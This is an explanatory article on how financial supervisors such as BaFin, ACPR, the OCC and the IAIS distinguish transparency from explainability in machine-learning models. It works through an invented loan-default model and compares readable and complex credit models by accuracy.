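# Explainability and full transparency of complex machine-learning models: how supervisors identify the key factors behind a decision

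## The difference between transparency and explainability

Transparency and explainability are two standards for how well people can understand a machine-learning model, a program that makes predictions from past data. A model is transparent when a person can completely understand its behaviour. It is explainable when a person can name and justify the main factors behind its decisions, even if nobody can follow its full workings. Banks and insurers use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which payments look like fraud, and many of these models are too complicated to be transparent.

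A financial supervisor is a public authority that inspects how financial firms run their business and can order them to change it. Germany's is BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. Supervisors rarely examine individual loans and mainly check whether a firm has its decisions under control. BaFin's *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends this to software. It says people inside and outside a bank must be able to understand and check an algorithm's decisions, just as they must with an employee's, but leaves open how much they have to understand.

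### A model small enough to read

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. According to BaFin's *Glossary of terms*, a machine-learning system learns without a programmer specifying which outcomes should follow from which data. To train a model for lending, a bank collects records of past loans, including what it knew about each borrower and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions match those records as closely as possible. The trained model is the calculation with those numbers fixed. The bank enters a new applicant's details, called features, and gets a prediction back.

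In an invented example, a lender's model has only three yes-or-no features: high debt (D), a recent missed payment (M) and a short account history (S). The model returns the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay), and the lender refuses anyone at 20% or more.

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Short history (S) | Predicted default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4% | approve |
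| yes | no | no | 8% | approve |
| no | yes | no | 10% | approve |
| no | no | yes | 6% | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 24% | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 10% | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 12% | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 30% | refuse |

The model is fully transparent because anyone who reads these eight rows knows what it will predict for every possible applicant. A reader can shorten the table to one rule, since the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debt and a recent missed payment. A short account history raises the percentages but never changes a decision.

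Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows in a table that lists a model's decision for every combination of features. With 30 features, a modest number for a credit model, the table would have 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. Reading one row a second nonstop would take 34 years. The lender could publish the whole table without explaining its decisions to anyone.

### How a model becomes a black box

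No lender has a billion past borrowers, so nobody could fill in such a table by counting the defaults in each row. The learning algorithm has to fit a formula that covers all the combinations with far fewer numbers. The simplest formula adds points. For the three-feature lender, it would start at 4 and add 4 for high debt, 6 for a missed payment and 2 for a short history. With 30 features, a scorecard like this has 31 numbers, and a person can still read it.

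The scorecard reproduces six of the eight rows exactly, but it gives 14% instead of 24% for high debt plus a missed payment, and 16% instead of 30% for all three features together. Both estimates fall below the 20% line, so a lender using the scorecard would approve everybody. High debt and a missed payment together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this an interaction, and simple addition cannot capture it. Complex models are appealing largely because they pick up such combinations without anyone having to list them, and 30 features have 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples.

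One common design uses decision trees. A single tree is a chain of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction, and a short one is easy to read. Complex versions add up or average the answers of hundreds of trees. A patient person can follow any one tree, but the score depends on all of them, and a change in one feature can send the applicant down a different branch in dozens of trees at once.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. After the first layer, there may be no number that represents only debt or only missed payments, because the units have combined them with each other and with the other inputs. The next layer then combines these combinations.

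A black box is a model whose path from inputs to output a person cannot follow. The term is a little misleading, because nothing need be hidden, and a computer could print out every step of the arithmetic. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the non-linear interaction of many parameters, which number in the thousands in a deep neural network and in the billions in a large language model. Firms accept this because such models are often profitable. Researchers at the Frankfurt institute SAFE note in a white paper on credit scoring that flexible models often predict more accurately, but that it is hard to say why one gave a particular applicant a particular score.

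### BaFin's two definitions

BaFin's 2018 study of how big data and artificial intelligence might change finance, *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz*, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means that a system's behaviour is completely comprehensible, while explainability means that someone can show the main factors that influenced a particular decision. BaFin judged explainability to be technically much easier to achieve. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, led the technical side of the study, as BaFin's president recounts in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

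BaFin's German text says the requirement for transparency is "häufig nicht erfüllbar", meaning that it often cannot be met. The English wording is stronger. According to Nikolova's *Senior management to be responsible for processes based on big data*, a report for the trade site FinanceFeeds, the demand "can almost never be fulfilled". The German fits the rest of the passage better, because BaFin says only that many models are necessarily complex and goes on to describe two ways of producing transparent systems.

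One way to make a model's decisions understandable is to train a readable model from the start, such as a decision tree. BaFin recommends this where transparency matters more than the quality of the result. The other is to keep the complex model and fit a simple one, called a surrogate, that imitates it. BaFin's example is TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm that derives a decision tree from a trained neural network.

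A surrogate probably doesn't count as a form of transparency. Someone who reads it understands the surrogate completely, but understands the original model only as far as the two agree. If the lender above offered its scorecard as a readable substitute for the real model, the scorecard would match the model on six of the eight rows and be wrong about every refusal.

BaFin's two definitions also differ in scope. Transparency covers the whole model in full, while explainability covers the most important factors in one decision. So some cases fit neither definition. For example, a printout of every multiplication a neural network performed for one applicant is a complete account of one decision, but it is almost useless because it doesn't pick out what mattered most.

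### What it takes to name the main factors

In its section on the two terms, BaFin cites *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard. The group found little consistency in when American law demands explanations from human decision-makers. It found much more consistency in what people want to know when they demand an explanation, which is whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. According to the group, an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input was "determinative or influential", and it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

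The model estimates a 30% risk for the applicant with all three features, and the lender refuses the application. The estimate would have been 12% with lower debt or 10% with no missed payment, and either change would have led to approval. With a longer account history it would have been 24%, and the lender would still have refused. Debt and the missed payment therefore determined the decision, while the short history raised the estimate without changing the outcome. If the lender gave "short account history" as the reason for refusal, it would be explaining the decision wrongly, even though that factor did affect the estimate.

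The comparison question can be answered the same way. A neighbour with a missed payment and a short history but no high debt gets the loan at 12%, and debt is the only difference between the two cases. Someone with none of the three features is at 4%, which is 26 points below this applicant. Dividing those 26 points among the features is harder and needs a separate method, because part of the effect comes from debt and the missed payment together.

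Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that explanation at this level should generally be technically feasible for AI systems, though sometimes onerous in practice, and that for now the law should hold AI to about the same standard as people. The comparison with people makes BaFin's lower demand look more reasonable. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal without describing every thought behind it, and colleagues can check those reasons against the file.

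### The same words with other meanings

Terminology differs between BaFin and other authorities. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that explainability has no commonly agreed definition and collect several. The best known is probably the one behind the British rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*. Outside finance, many organisations follow the US standards agency NIST, whose framework for managing AI risk covers the terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has its own version in its AI Principles.

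| Who | What "explainability" means | Nearest term in BaFin's pair |
|---|---|---|
| BaFin | The main factors behind one concrete decision can be shown | – |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (FSI) | The extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human | Explainability |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | The degree to which a model's workings can be understood in non-technical terms | A softened transparency |
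| OECD | People affected by an outcome can understand how it came about, from easily understood information | Explainability, for the customer |
| US regulatory agencies | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Either |
| NIST | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation | Closer to transparency |

These differences could matter in an inspection. Suppose the lender's file lists, for each refused applicant, the two features that led to the refusal. That meets BaFin's definition, but it is much less clear that it meets the British one, which concerns explaining the model's workings in plain language. The OECD's definition concerns explanations for a different reader, the refused applicant.

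The most confusing term is "interpretability". In their FSI paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define it as the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings. They use "interpretability" for how the model arrived at an output and "explainability" for why. NIST uses "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in a footnote. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change. Academic writers also mostly say "interpretability" where policymakers say "explainability". A supplier that promises an "interpretable" credit model may therefore mean something like the eight-row table, or may mean that every decision comes with a sentence of reasons.

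In the FSI usage, a model that people can understand from the inside is also explainable, but not every explainable model can be understood this way. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat both properties as matters of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much explainability is enough depends on what the model is used for.

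"Transparency" can also mean disclosure. In NIST's framework, it is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, including information about training data, intended uses and who decided to deploy the system. European law leans toward this meaning, but less clearly. Article 13 of the draft EU AI Act dealt with transparency but required that users be able to "interpret the system's output", which some readers took as a duty to explain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls on legislators to clarify whether explainability was a separate obligation or part of transparency. The final Act has a separate article, Article 86, on the explanation of individual decisions.

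Defining transparency as disclosure nearly reverses BaFin's ranking. Firms with complex models often cannot meet BaFin's demand for transparency, whereas a firm can satisfy a duty of disclosure by sending documents and may still be unable to say why it refused an applicant. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) uses a further definition, which depends on who is asking. A system is transparent to someone in a given role if it can in principle provide the information that this role needs. By that test, the lender's model could be transparent to a refused applicant, who needs two facts, and opaque to the bank's own risk department, which needs many more.

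### Open models without reasons, secret models with them

Because disclosure and explanation are different things, a firm can have either one alone.

If the lender replaced its table with a 30-feature neural network and put the code and every weight online, a refused applicant with some programming skill could recompute the score exactly. The applicant would still not know whether the debt caused the refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly observe that even when a large language model's weights are public, it remains hard to assess how the model will behave and where its limits lie.

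Suppose the lender keeps the three-feature table secret and only lets an inspector submit applications and see the results. The inspector enters the refused applicant's file and gets 30%. Changing one entry at a time gives 12% for debt, 10% for the missed payment, and 24% for account history. After these four runs, the inspector knows that debt and the missed payment were decisive, without having seen the table. For a model with 30 features, the same method takes 31 runs, while the full table would have a billion rows.

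The distinction matters commercially because firms worry that a duty to explain will force them to reveal trade secrets. Doshi-Velez and colleagues take this concern seriously and describe ways to design systems that provide explanations while limiting what they disclose.

Secrecy still has drawbacks. The inspector's four runs concern one applicant, and they are useful only if the terminal runs the same model that turned the applicant down. Anyone judging whether a model is sound in general will want to know how its developers trained it and on what data. Banks that buy their models often don't have this information. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties.

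### Local, global and post hoc explanations

A local explanation covers one decision, like the account of the refused applicant above, and BaFin's definition asks only for this kind. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. For the invented lender, it might be that a missed payment always raises predicted default, by 6 points when debt is low and by 16 or 20 points when debt is high. This tells us more than the reason for one refusal but less than the full table, because it gives only the tendencies. It therefore falls between BaFin's two terms. Firms' replies summarised in BaFin's *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019) already separate the explainability of the model from that of the individual decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations, and customers more about local ones.

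A readable model serves as its own explanation. A black box has to be explained afterwards with a separate method, which is called post hoc explanation. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the black box's predictions for inputs similar to a single case. Another, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of the prediction. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result, for example that the lender would have approved a loan if the applicant had not missed a payment.

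One argument for these methods is that readers can take in only so much information. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate from cognitive load research that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once. By this rule of thumb, even the eight-row table is at the limit, and a customer or board member will absorb only about two or three key factors.

A post hoc explanation is also separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly. An explanation that describes the model correctly is called faithful. If a clerk at the small lender wrongly gives "short account history" as the reason for a refusal, anyone with the table can quickly see the error. The same reason would sound just as plausible in a letter from a lender whose model uses 30 features, but nobody has that lender's table to check it against.

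## Why supervisors require an explanation, and how much

Supervisors require lenders to explain even accurate models, first of all because someone has to be responsible for the decisions. In Germany, section 25a of the Banking Act makes the management board responsible for the bank's proper organisation, and BaFin said in 2018 that humans stay accountable when algorithms take over part of the work. A board can hardly answer for refusing a loan if nobody in the bank can find out why it was refused. BaFin says companies are quick to argue that an innovative algorithm forecasts very precisely but that nobody can trace how. It calls this argument unacceptable and advises boards to reject it too, because it may be a sign of a badly organised bank.

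Accuracy figures can also mislead. Developers usually train a model on some of their records and test its predictions on the rest, but both sets come from the same source and share its faults. If clerks used to log late payments strictly for one group of customers and leniently for another, a model that reproduces the difference will score well on the test. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document from the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR, warn that test data almost inevitably differ from the data a model receives in use, even when the test data come from another period. They also found that firms tended to neglect the risk of a model reinforcing existing biases.

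A model's error typically affects far more people than one clerk's mistake, and BaFin thinks it may be harder to spot. Such an error can also hurt the firm. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose 2025 paper Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, worries that an insurer could underprice a risk without noticing until its profits and balance sheet suffer.

The people affected have a more practical need for reasons, because they may have to dispute an error. Suppose the missed payment in the refused applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The model's 30% estimate is then calculated correctly from a wrong input. If the lender gives "missed payment" as a reason, the applicant can dispute the entry. Once it is corrected, the estimate falls to 10% and the lender approves the loan. Without that reason, the applicant would not know which entry to dispute.

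### The objection that results are enough

BaFin consulted on its 2018 study and received 31 responses from industry associations, individual firms, authorities and academics. Its 2019 summary is anonymous. BaFin didn't count the responses on each side because it saw no fair way to weigh an association against a single institution. Some respondents said explaining models was in firms' own interest. Others thought the requirement unreasonable, since it is difficult or impossible to trace in detail how a deep-learning model reaches a decision. They wanted supervisors to concentrate on results, and said firms could and should provide evidence of a model's forecast quality and stability. They also thought it unrealistic to check every individual decision, and feared that strict rules would put banks and insurers at a disadvantage against big technology companies.

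Dutch supervisors cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that capital rules require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive", while AI models sometimes give counterintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. A supervisor who accepts only familiar-sounding reasons could therefore reject a correct finding.

BaFin is also open to checking results. Its study suggested that supervisors might examine them in addition to documentation, and for money-laundering detection it wants clear standards for how much suspicious activity an algorithm catches and how well it screens out the rest. The dispute is therefore about whether results can replace explanations. The objectors weakened their case a little because they also doubted that supervisors should use predefined test scenarios, arguing that firms' models might become too closely fitted to them. Without independent tests,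 a supervisor would depend heavily on figures from the firm.

### A model that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose the invented lender adds the applicant's town to its model. It has records of 10,000 past loans. In most places 6% of borrowers defaulted, but in one town, which had 1,000 of the loans, 30% defaulted because the main factory closed during those years. The lender trains the model on 8,000 records and tests it on the other 2,000. The model predicts a 30% default rate for the town, and about 60 of the roughly 200 test loans from there did default. The prediction is accurate, but those borrowers were at risk because they lost their jobs.

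Then a new employer arrives, and the risk in the town falls to 6%, the same as everywhere else. The model still refuses everybody who lives there, although about 94 of every 100 would have repaid. The lender can't see this in its results, because they cover only approved borrowers. The model predicts that 6% of those borrowers will default, and 6% do. It could pass every check of forecast quality and stability for years.

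A list of key factors would quickly expose the problem. It would show "town" as the reason for refusing people with low debt and a clean payment record, and a loan officer who knew about the new employer would object.

Results testing would reveal the error without an explanation if the lender approved a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 50 people from the town, the model would predict 15 defaults, but only about 3 would happen. The experiment would be expensive if the model turned out to be right, though, and in the meantime the refused applicants still wouldn't know what to contest.

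Even a truthful explanation can fail to reveal an error in a model. Suppose staff often entered the missed-payment flag only after a borrower had stopped repaying that same loan. In the old records, the flag would then almost always accompany default, and the model would learn to rely on it. Asked for the main factor, the lender would truthfully answer "missed payment", and a reviewer would probably accept this because it sounds sensible. But the model would approve new applicants whose troubles hadn't started yet, because they wouldn't have the flag. The error would show up in the results, because more approved borrowers would default than the model forecast.

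The objectors are therefore right that supervisors need evidence on results, and that an explanation that sounds good can't replace it. But their proposal works badly where a firm never learns the outcome of its decisions, as when it refuses a loan.

### Setting the required level

Some uses of a model need more explanation than others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite four factors from a Canadian report: what needs explaining, the audience, the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. American bank examiners consider reversibility, and adding it gives a firm a workable set of questions to ask about each use.

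1. What does the decision do to people, or to the firm's solvency (its ability to pay what it owes)? Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say higher standards typically apply where a firm has to justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could be costly.
2. Can the firm reverse the decision? Someone can correct a badly worded memo in a minute, but money sent to a fraudster is usually gone.
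3. How complex is the model? People are less likely to notice an error in a complex model by looking at it, so the need for explanation rises just as explanation becomes harder. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that the rules make explainability most relevant for the models that lack it.
4. Who will read the explanation? A firm needs an answer for each reader, so one model can have several required levels.

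If the required explanation is more than the complex model can support, the firm has to switch to a simpler model or use the complex one for a less important task, unless the supervisor allows an exception because the complex model performs much better.

### ACPR's four levels

Dupont and colleagues at ACPR propose a scale for the depth of an explanation. They admit that it oversimplifies, since depth varies continuously, but it lets a firm and its supervisor state what they expect.

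| Level | Question | How to produce it | For the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, in outline, and what is it for? | Watch outputs as inputs change, or write an information sheet | "The model estimates default risk from debt, missed payments and account history" |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplify material from levels 3 and 4, perhaps with a counterfactual, or train the model to give reasons | "We refused you because you have high debt and a recent missed payment" |
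| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work? | Apply explanation methods to the model and analyse its structure and data | "A missed payment adds 6 points when debt is low and 16 or 20 when it is high" |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, all the datasets and the model's parameters | The full table, with the code and loan records behind it |

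The same model can be explained at several levels. In an example from Dupont and colleagues, a firm that uses a decision tree can describe every branch (level 4) or state only that it uses a decision tree with certain inputs (level 1). The level 1 explanation is enough where nobody needs the details or where the firm must not disclose them.

BaFin's explainability corresponds to level 2. Its transparency is closest to level 4, though that level concerns proof that a model works correctly, which is not the same as complete understanding. Auditors could rebuild a 30-feature neural network exactly and still have to run it to find out its decision on the next applicant. With the eight-row table, they could simply look up the decision. The scorecard that approves everybody would count as a level 3 explanation of that table, but a bad one, so a high level doesn't guarantee that an explanation is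 correct.

The level a firm must reach on the scale depends on the reader and the risk. Dupont and colleagues want simple explanations for customers, explanations in terms of business performance for the teams that monitor a model, and technically accurate ones for auditors. For a model that calculates solvency margins, they suggest level 4 for the validation team (reviewers who check the model before the firm uses it) but only level 2 for the governing bodies that approve it. For an online insurance quote, they suggest level 2 for the customer, because the law obliges the seller to explain why it offers this product, and level 3 for the internal auditor. These were proposals for discussion, and Dupont (2020), in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, counted 26 written responses to them from banks, technology suppliers, consultants, trade associations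 and researchers.

More detail would not necessarily help a customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singaporean guidance that technical explanations may not be enough for an average consumer, who could find a counterfactual more useful. They note that most existing requirements don't distinguish between readers.

### How American examiners rank uses

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners judge how banks use AI. It announced the framework in a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The US government now uses that term for all AI, including ordinary systems. The framework applies mainly to generative systems, which produce text and other content, and to agents that can act on their own (OCC, 2026). Conventional models such as the loan table fall under the OCC's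 general guidance on model risk.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The law firm Crowell & Moring reproduces the four tiers in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

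| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly and partly or fully autonomously, with high impact and little or no way to reverse it | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds |
| 2. High | Acts directly under human monitoring, or weighs heavily in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with reversible effects | Summarising documents for credit memos |
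| 4. Low | Takes no direct action, stays under full human control and handles no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

Explainability is one of seven factors behind the ranking. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists the others as the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, and provenance (where the system comes from). *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), an article on the legal site Legal 500, reports that the OCC understands explainability as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices, the letters in which American lenders tell applicants why they were refused. That is about level 2 on ACPR's scale.

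For ACPR, a risky use calls for a deeper explanation. The OCC can also rank a use as riskier because its outputs are hard to explain. A bank could in principle lower that risk by choosing a more explainable system, though the stakes of the decision would stay the same.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. According to an article in the National Law Review, it also has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, so it leaves much to the individual examiner.

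### What the IAIS wants from insurers

In its 2025 paper, the IAIS applies its existing principles for insurance supervision to AI. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the paper says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully. Such explanations matter most where a system materially affects consumers or solvency, or where the insurer uses it to meet a legal requirement.

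The IAIS leaves insurers several ways to comply. They could use only simple systems, or keep a traditional model and use a complex one just to challenge and fine-tune it. They could also deploy a complex system with explanation tools such as LIME or Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), as long as they recognise the tools' limitations. If the risks are high or the tools fall short, they should consider a simpler model. If a system is still too complex to explain as well as it should be, the IAIS expects the insurer to adopt and document other safeguards, such as stricter data management and human oversight. A system that is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

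Like ACPR, the IAIS expects auditors and supervisors to get more technical information than policyholders. But the two may disagree about claims. For an AI system that proposes compensation, ACPR suggested that the customer needs only a level 1 explanation, since the main risk was an unhappy customer. The IAIS says explainability is especially important for claims decisions and disputes. The IAIS's view seems better for a reduced or rejected claim, because a policyholder can't challenge the decision without knowing what led to it.

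### Three uses compared

The loan model's stakes are high for applicants, who can apply again after a refusal but may have lost the house by then. The applicant therefore needs a level 2 explanation, as does the manager who has to defend the decision. A validator needs at least level 3, and level 4 would be sensible if the bank also uses the scores to calculate its capital, as Dupont and colleagues say it can. If the model is the eight-row table, the lender can easily give every reader all of it, but even a reliable level 2 explanation takes work for a 30-feature neural network.

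A fraud alert is less serious if it only sends a payment to an analyst, who then investigates as before. For a similar case, alerts about assets that a bank may have to freeze, Dupont and colleagues suggest explanation level 1 for the analyst, level 2 for internal control and level 3 for the auditor. Level 1 is enough for the analyst only if the alert doesn't change how the analyst works. Once analysts rely on the score, they need to know what triggered it, especially because people may feel more responsible for contradicting an algorithm than for agreeing with it. Customers should probably get no more than level 1, because fraudsters would learn from detailed reasons what to avoid. Results testing works better here than in lending, since an investigation often shows whether an alert was right. If the system could release held payments by itself, it would be in Tier 1, based on the OCC's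 examples.

An internal drafting tool may run on a large language model, which makes it by far the most complex of the three. But a level 1 information sheet about its purpose and known weaknesses is enough, because an employee reads each draft and can change or delete it. Checking that the finished text is correct doesn't require knowing why the tool chose a particular phrase.

| Reader | Loan decision | Fraud alert | Internal drafting tool |
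|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 2 | 1 | None |
| Staff and managers | 2 | 1 for the analyst, 2 for the manager | 1 |
| Validator | 3, or 4 if scores feed into capital | 3 | 1 |
| Supervisor | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These levels depend on how the bank uses the model. Under the OCC's examples, the drafting tool moves from Tier 4 to Tier 3 if the bank lets it summarise documents for credit memos, and to Tier 2 if it starts writing to customers on its own initiative, even though the model is the same.

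## Choosing between a readable model and a complex one

Once a firm knows how much explanation a use requires, it can look for a model that can provide it. Several types of model lie between an eight-row table and a neural network, and people can learn different things from reading each type.

### What people can read from each type

Banks mostly use logistic regression to estimate defaults. It works like a scorecard but adds its points on a scale of odds. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a 4% risk has odds of 4 to 96. The formula is

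log(odds of default) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature and each β is a number set in training. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and a reader can look up every one of these amounts.

If the invented lender fitted a logistic regression that matched the first four rows of its table, high debt would multiply the odds by 2.09, a missed payment by 2.67 and a short history by 1.53. The estimate for applicants with high debt and a missed payment would be 18.8% instead of 24%, so the lender would approve them. With all three features, the estimate would be 26.2% and the lender would still refuse. In the table, a longer account history wouldn't have helped the refused applicant, but in the logistic regression it would have lowered the estimate to 18.8% and led to approval, so the short history is now a key factor. The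 lender could therefore explain either model truthfully and would give the same applicant different reasons.

A short decision tree handles the combination easily. The lender's tree would check for high debt and, if it is present, for a missed payment. It makes all eight decisions correctly. But it has only three end points, so it can produce only three different percentages.

An additive model replaces the fixed multipliers with curves:

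log(odds of default) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve for one feature, and the bank can plot it. The curve for income might fall steeply and then flatten, which a single β can't express. One popular version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Its algorithm goes through the features one at a time, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this for up to about ten thousand rounds (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*). The small trees for each feature add up to its curve.

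An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. If the lender's logistic regression had an extra term that multiplied the odds by 1.36 when high debt and a missed payment occur together, it would make all eight decisions correctly, and no estimate would be off by more than 3 points. But pair terms can be hard to interpret. In loan data from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term that seemed to make small loans to high earners riskier than large loans to low earners, although the separate curves for loan size and income looked sensible. This may be because a pair term shows only a correction to the two curves. Dropping all the pair terms barely affected performance.

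Boosted-tree models add up the results of hundreds of trees, which makes them too complex to read, but a developer can restrict them. A monotonicity constraint prevents the estimated risk from falling when debt rises and everything else stays the same. A reader then knows the direction of each constrained feature's effect, for example that a higher income will never count against an applicant. The reader still doesn't know how large the effect is or how the features combine.

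An ordinary neural network can't be read directly, so any explanation of it has to come from post hoc methods. Some banks may soon face an even harder case with tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN-3. These are neural networks that their developers have already trained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. The bank enters its past loans and the new applicant's details, without training the model on them, and gets a prediction that depends on both the bank's table and the earlier training.

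### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop using black boxes for decisions with serious consequences. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When features have a clear meaning, as debt and payment records do, she often sees no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models once the data are well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team found errors in the data by reading the models, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

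Rudin's other main argument is that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because one that matched it in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a customer can't tell which group they are in. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms will have at least one.

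Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found it, CORELS, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

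The COMPAS example is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore between an open model and a secret one.

Rudin suggests lawmakers could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker rule would make firms report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a broad ban might drive companies away from useful work.

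Others have replied that the effect of readability on accuracy depends on the case. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats readability as a restriction on the models an algorithm may choose from, and finds that every possible relationship with accuracy can occur. The restriction reduces accuracy if it rules out a real pattern, as the simple scorecard does for the invented lender. It can improve accuracy when there are few records, because the algorithm has fewer ways to mistake chance for a pattern. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and several co-authors, finds no evidence of a general trade-off but accepts that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

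### How large the gap is

Most comparisons use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did slightly better than XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. An EBM with 10 features did about as well as the full models, which had more than 80. The team didn't tune the full models extensively, so the EBM's narrow lead over XGBoost may not mean much.

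*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests 33 methods on 14 loan datasets of between 1,000 and 532,428 records. TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, averaged 0.750. Two further experiments compare the leading models with logistic regression on fewer records or fewer defaults. *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark for tabular data, includes an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and covers a well-known set of 1,000 German loans.

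| Study | Data | Readable model | Complex model | Complex model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club, later loans | EBM 0.674 | XGBoost 0.669 | –0.006 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club, later loans | Logistic regression 0.665 | XGBoost 0.669 | 0.003 |
| *TabArena* | 1,000 German loans, tuned models | EBM 0.782 | CatBoost 0.795 | 0.013 |
| *TabArena* | 1,000 German loans, default settings | EBM 0.790 | CatBoost 0.789 | –0.001 |
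| Baesens and colleagues | 9 datasets cut to 750 records | Logistic regression 0.673 | TabPFN-3 0.700 | 0.027 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 6 datasets, 15% defaults | Logistic regression 0.716 | TabPFN-3 0.783 | 0.067 |
| Baesens and colleagues | 6 datasets, 0.25% defaults | Logistic regression 0.689 | TabPFN-3 0.718 | 0.029 |

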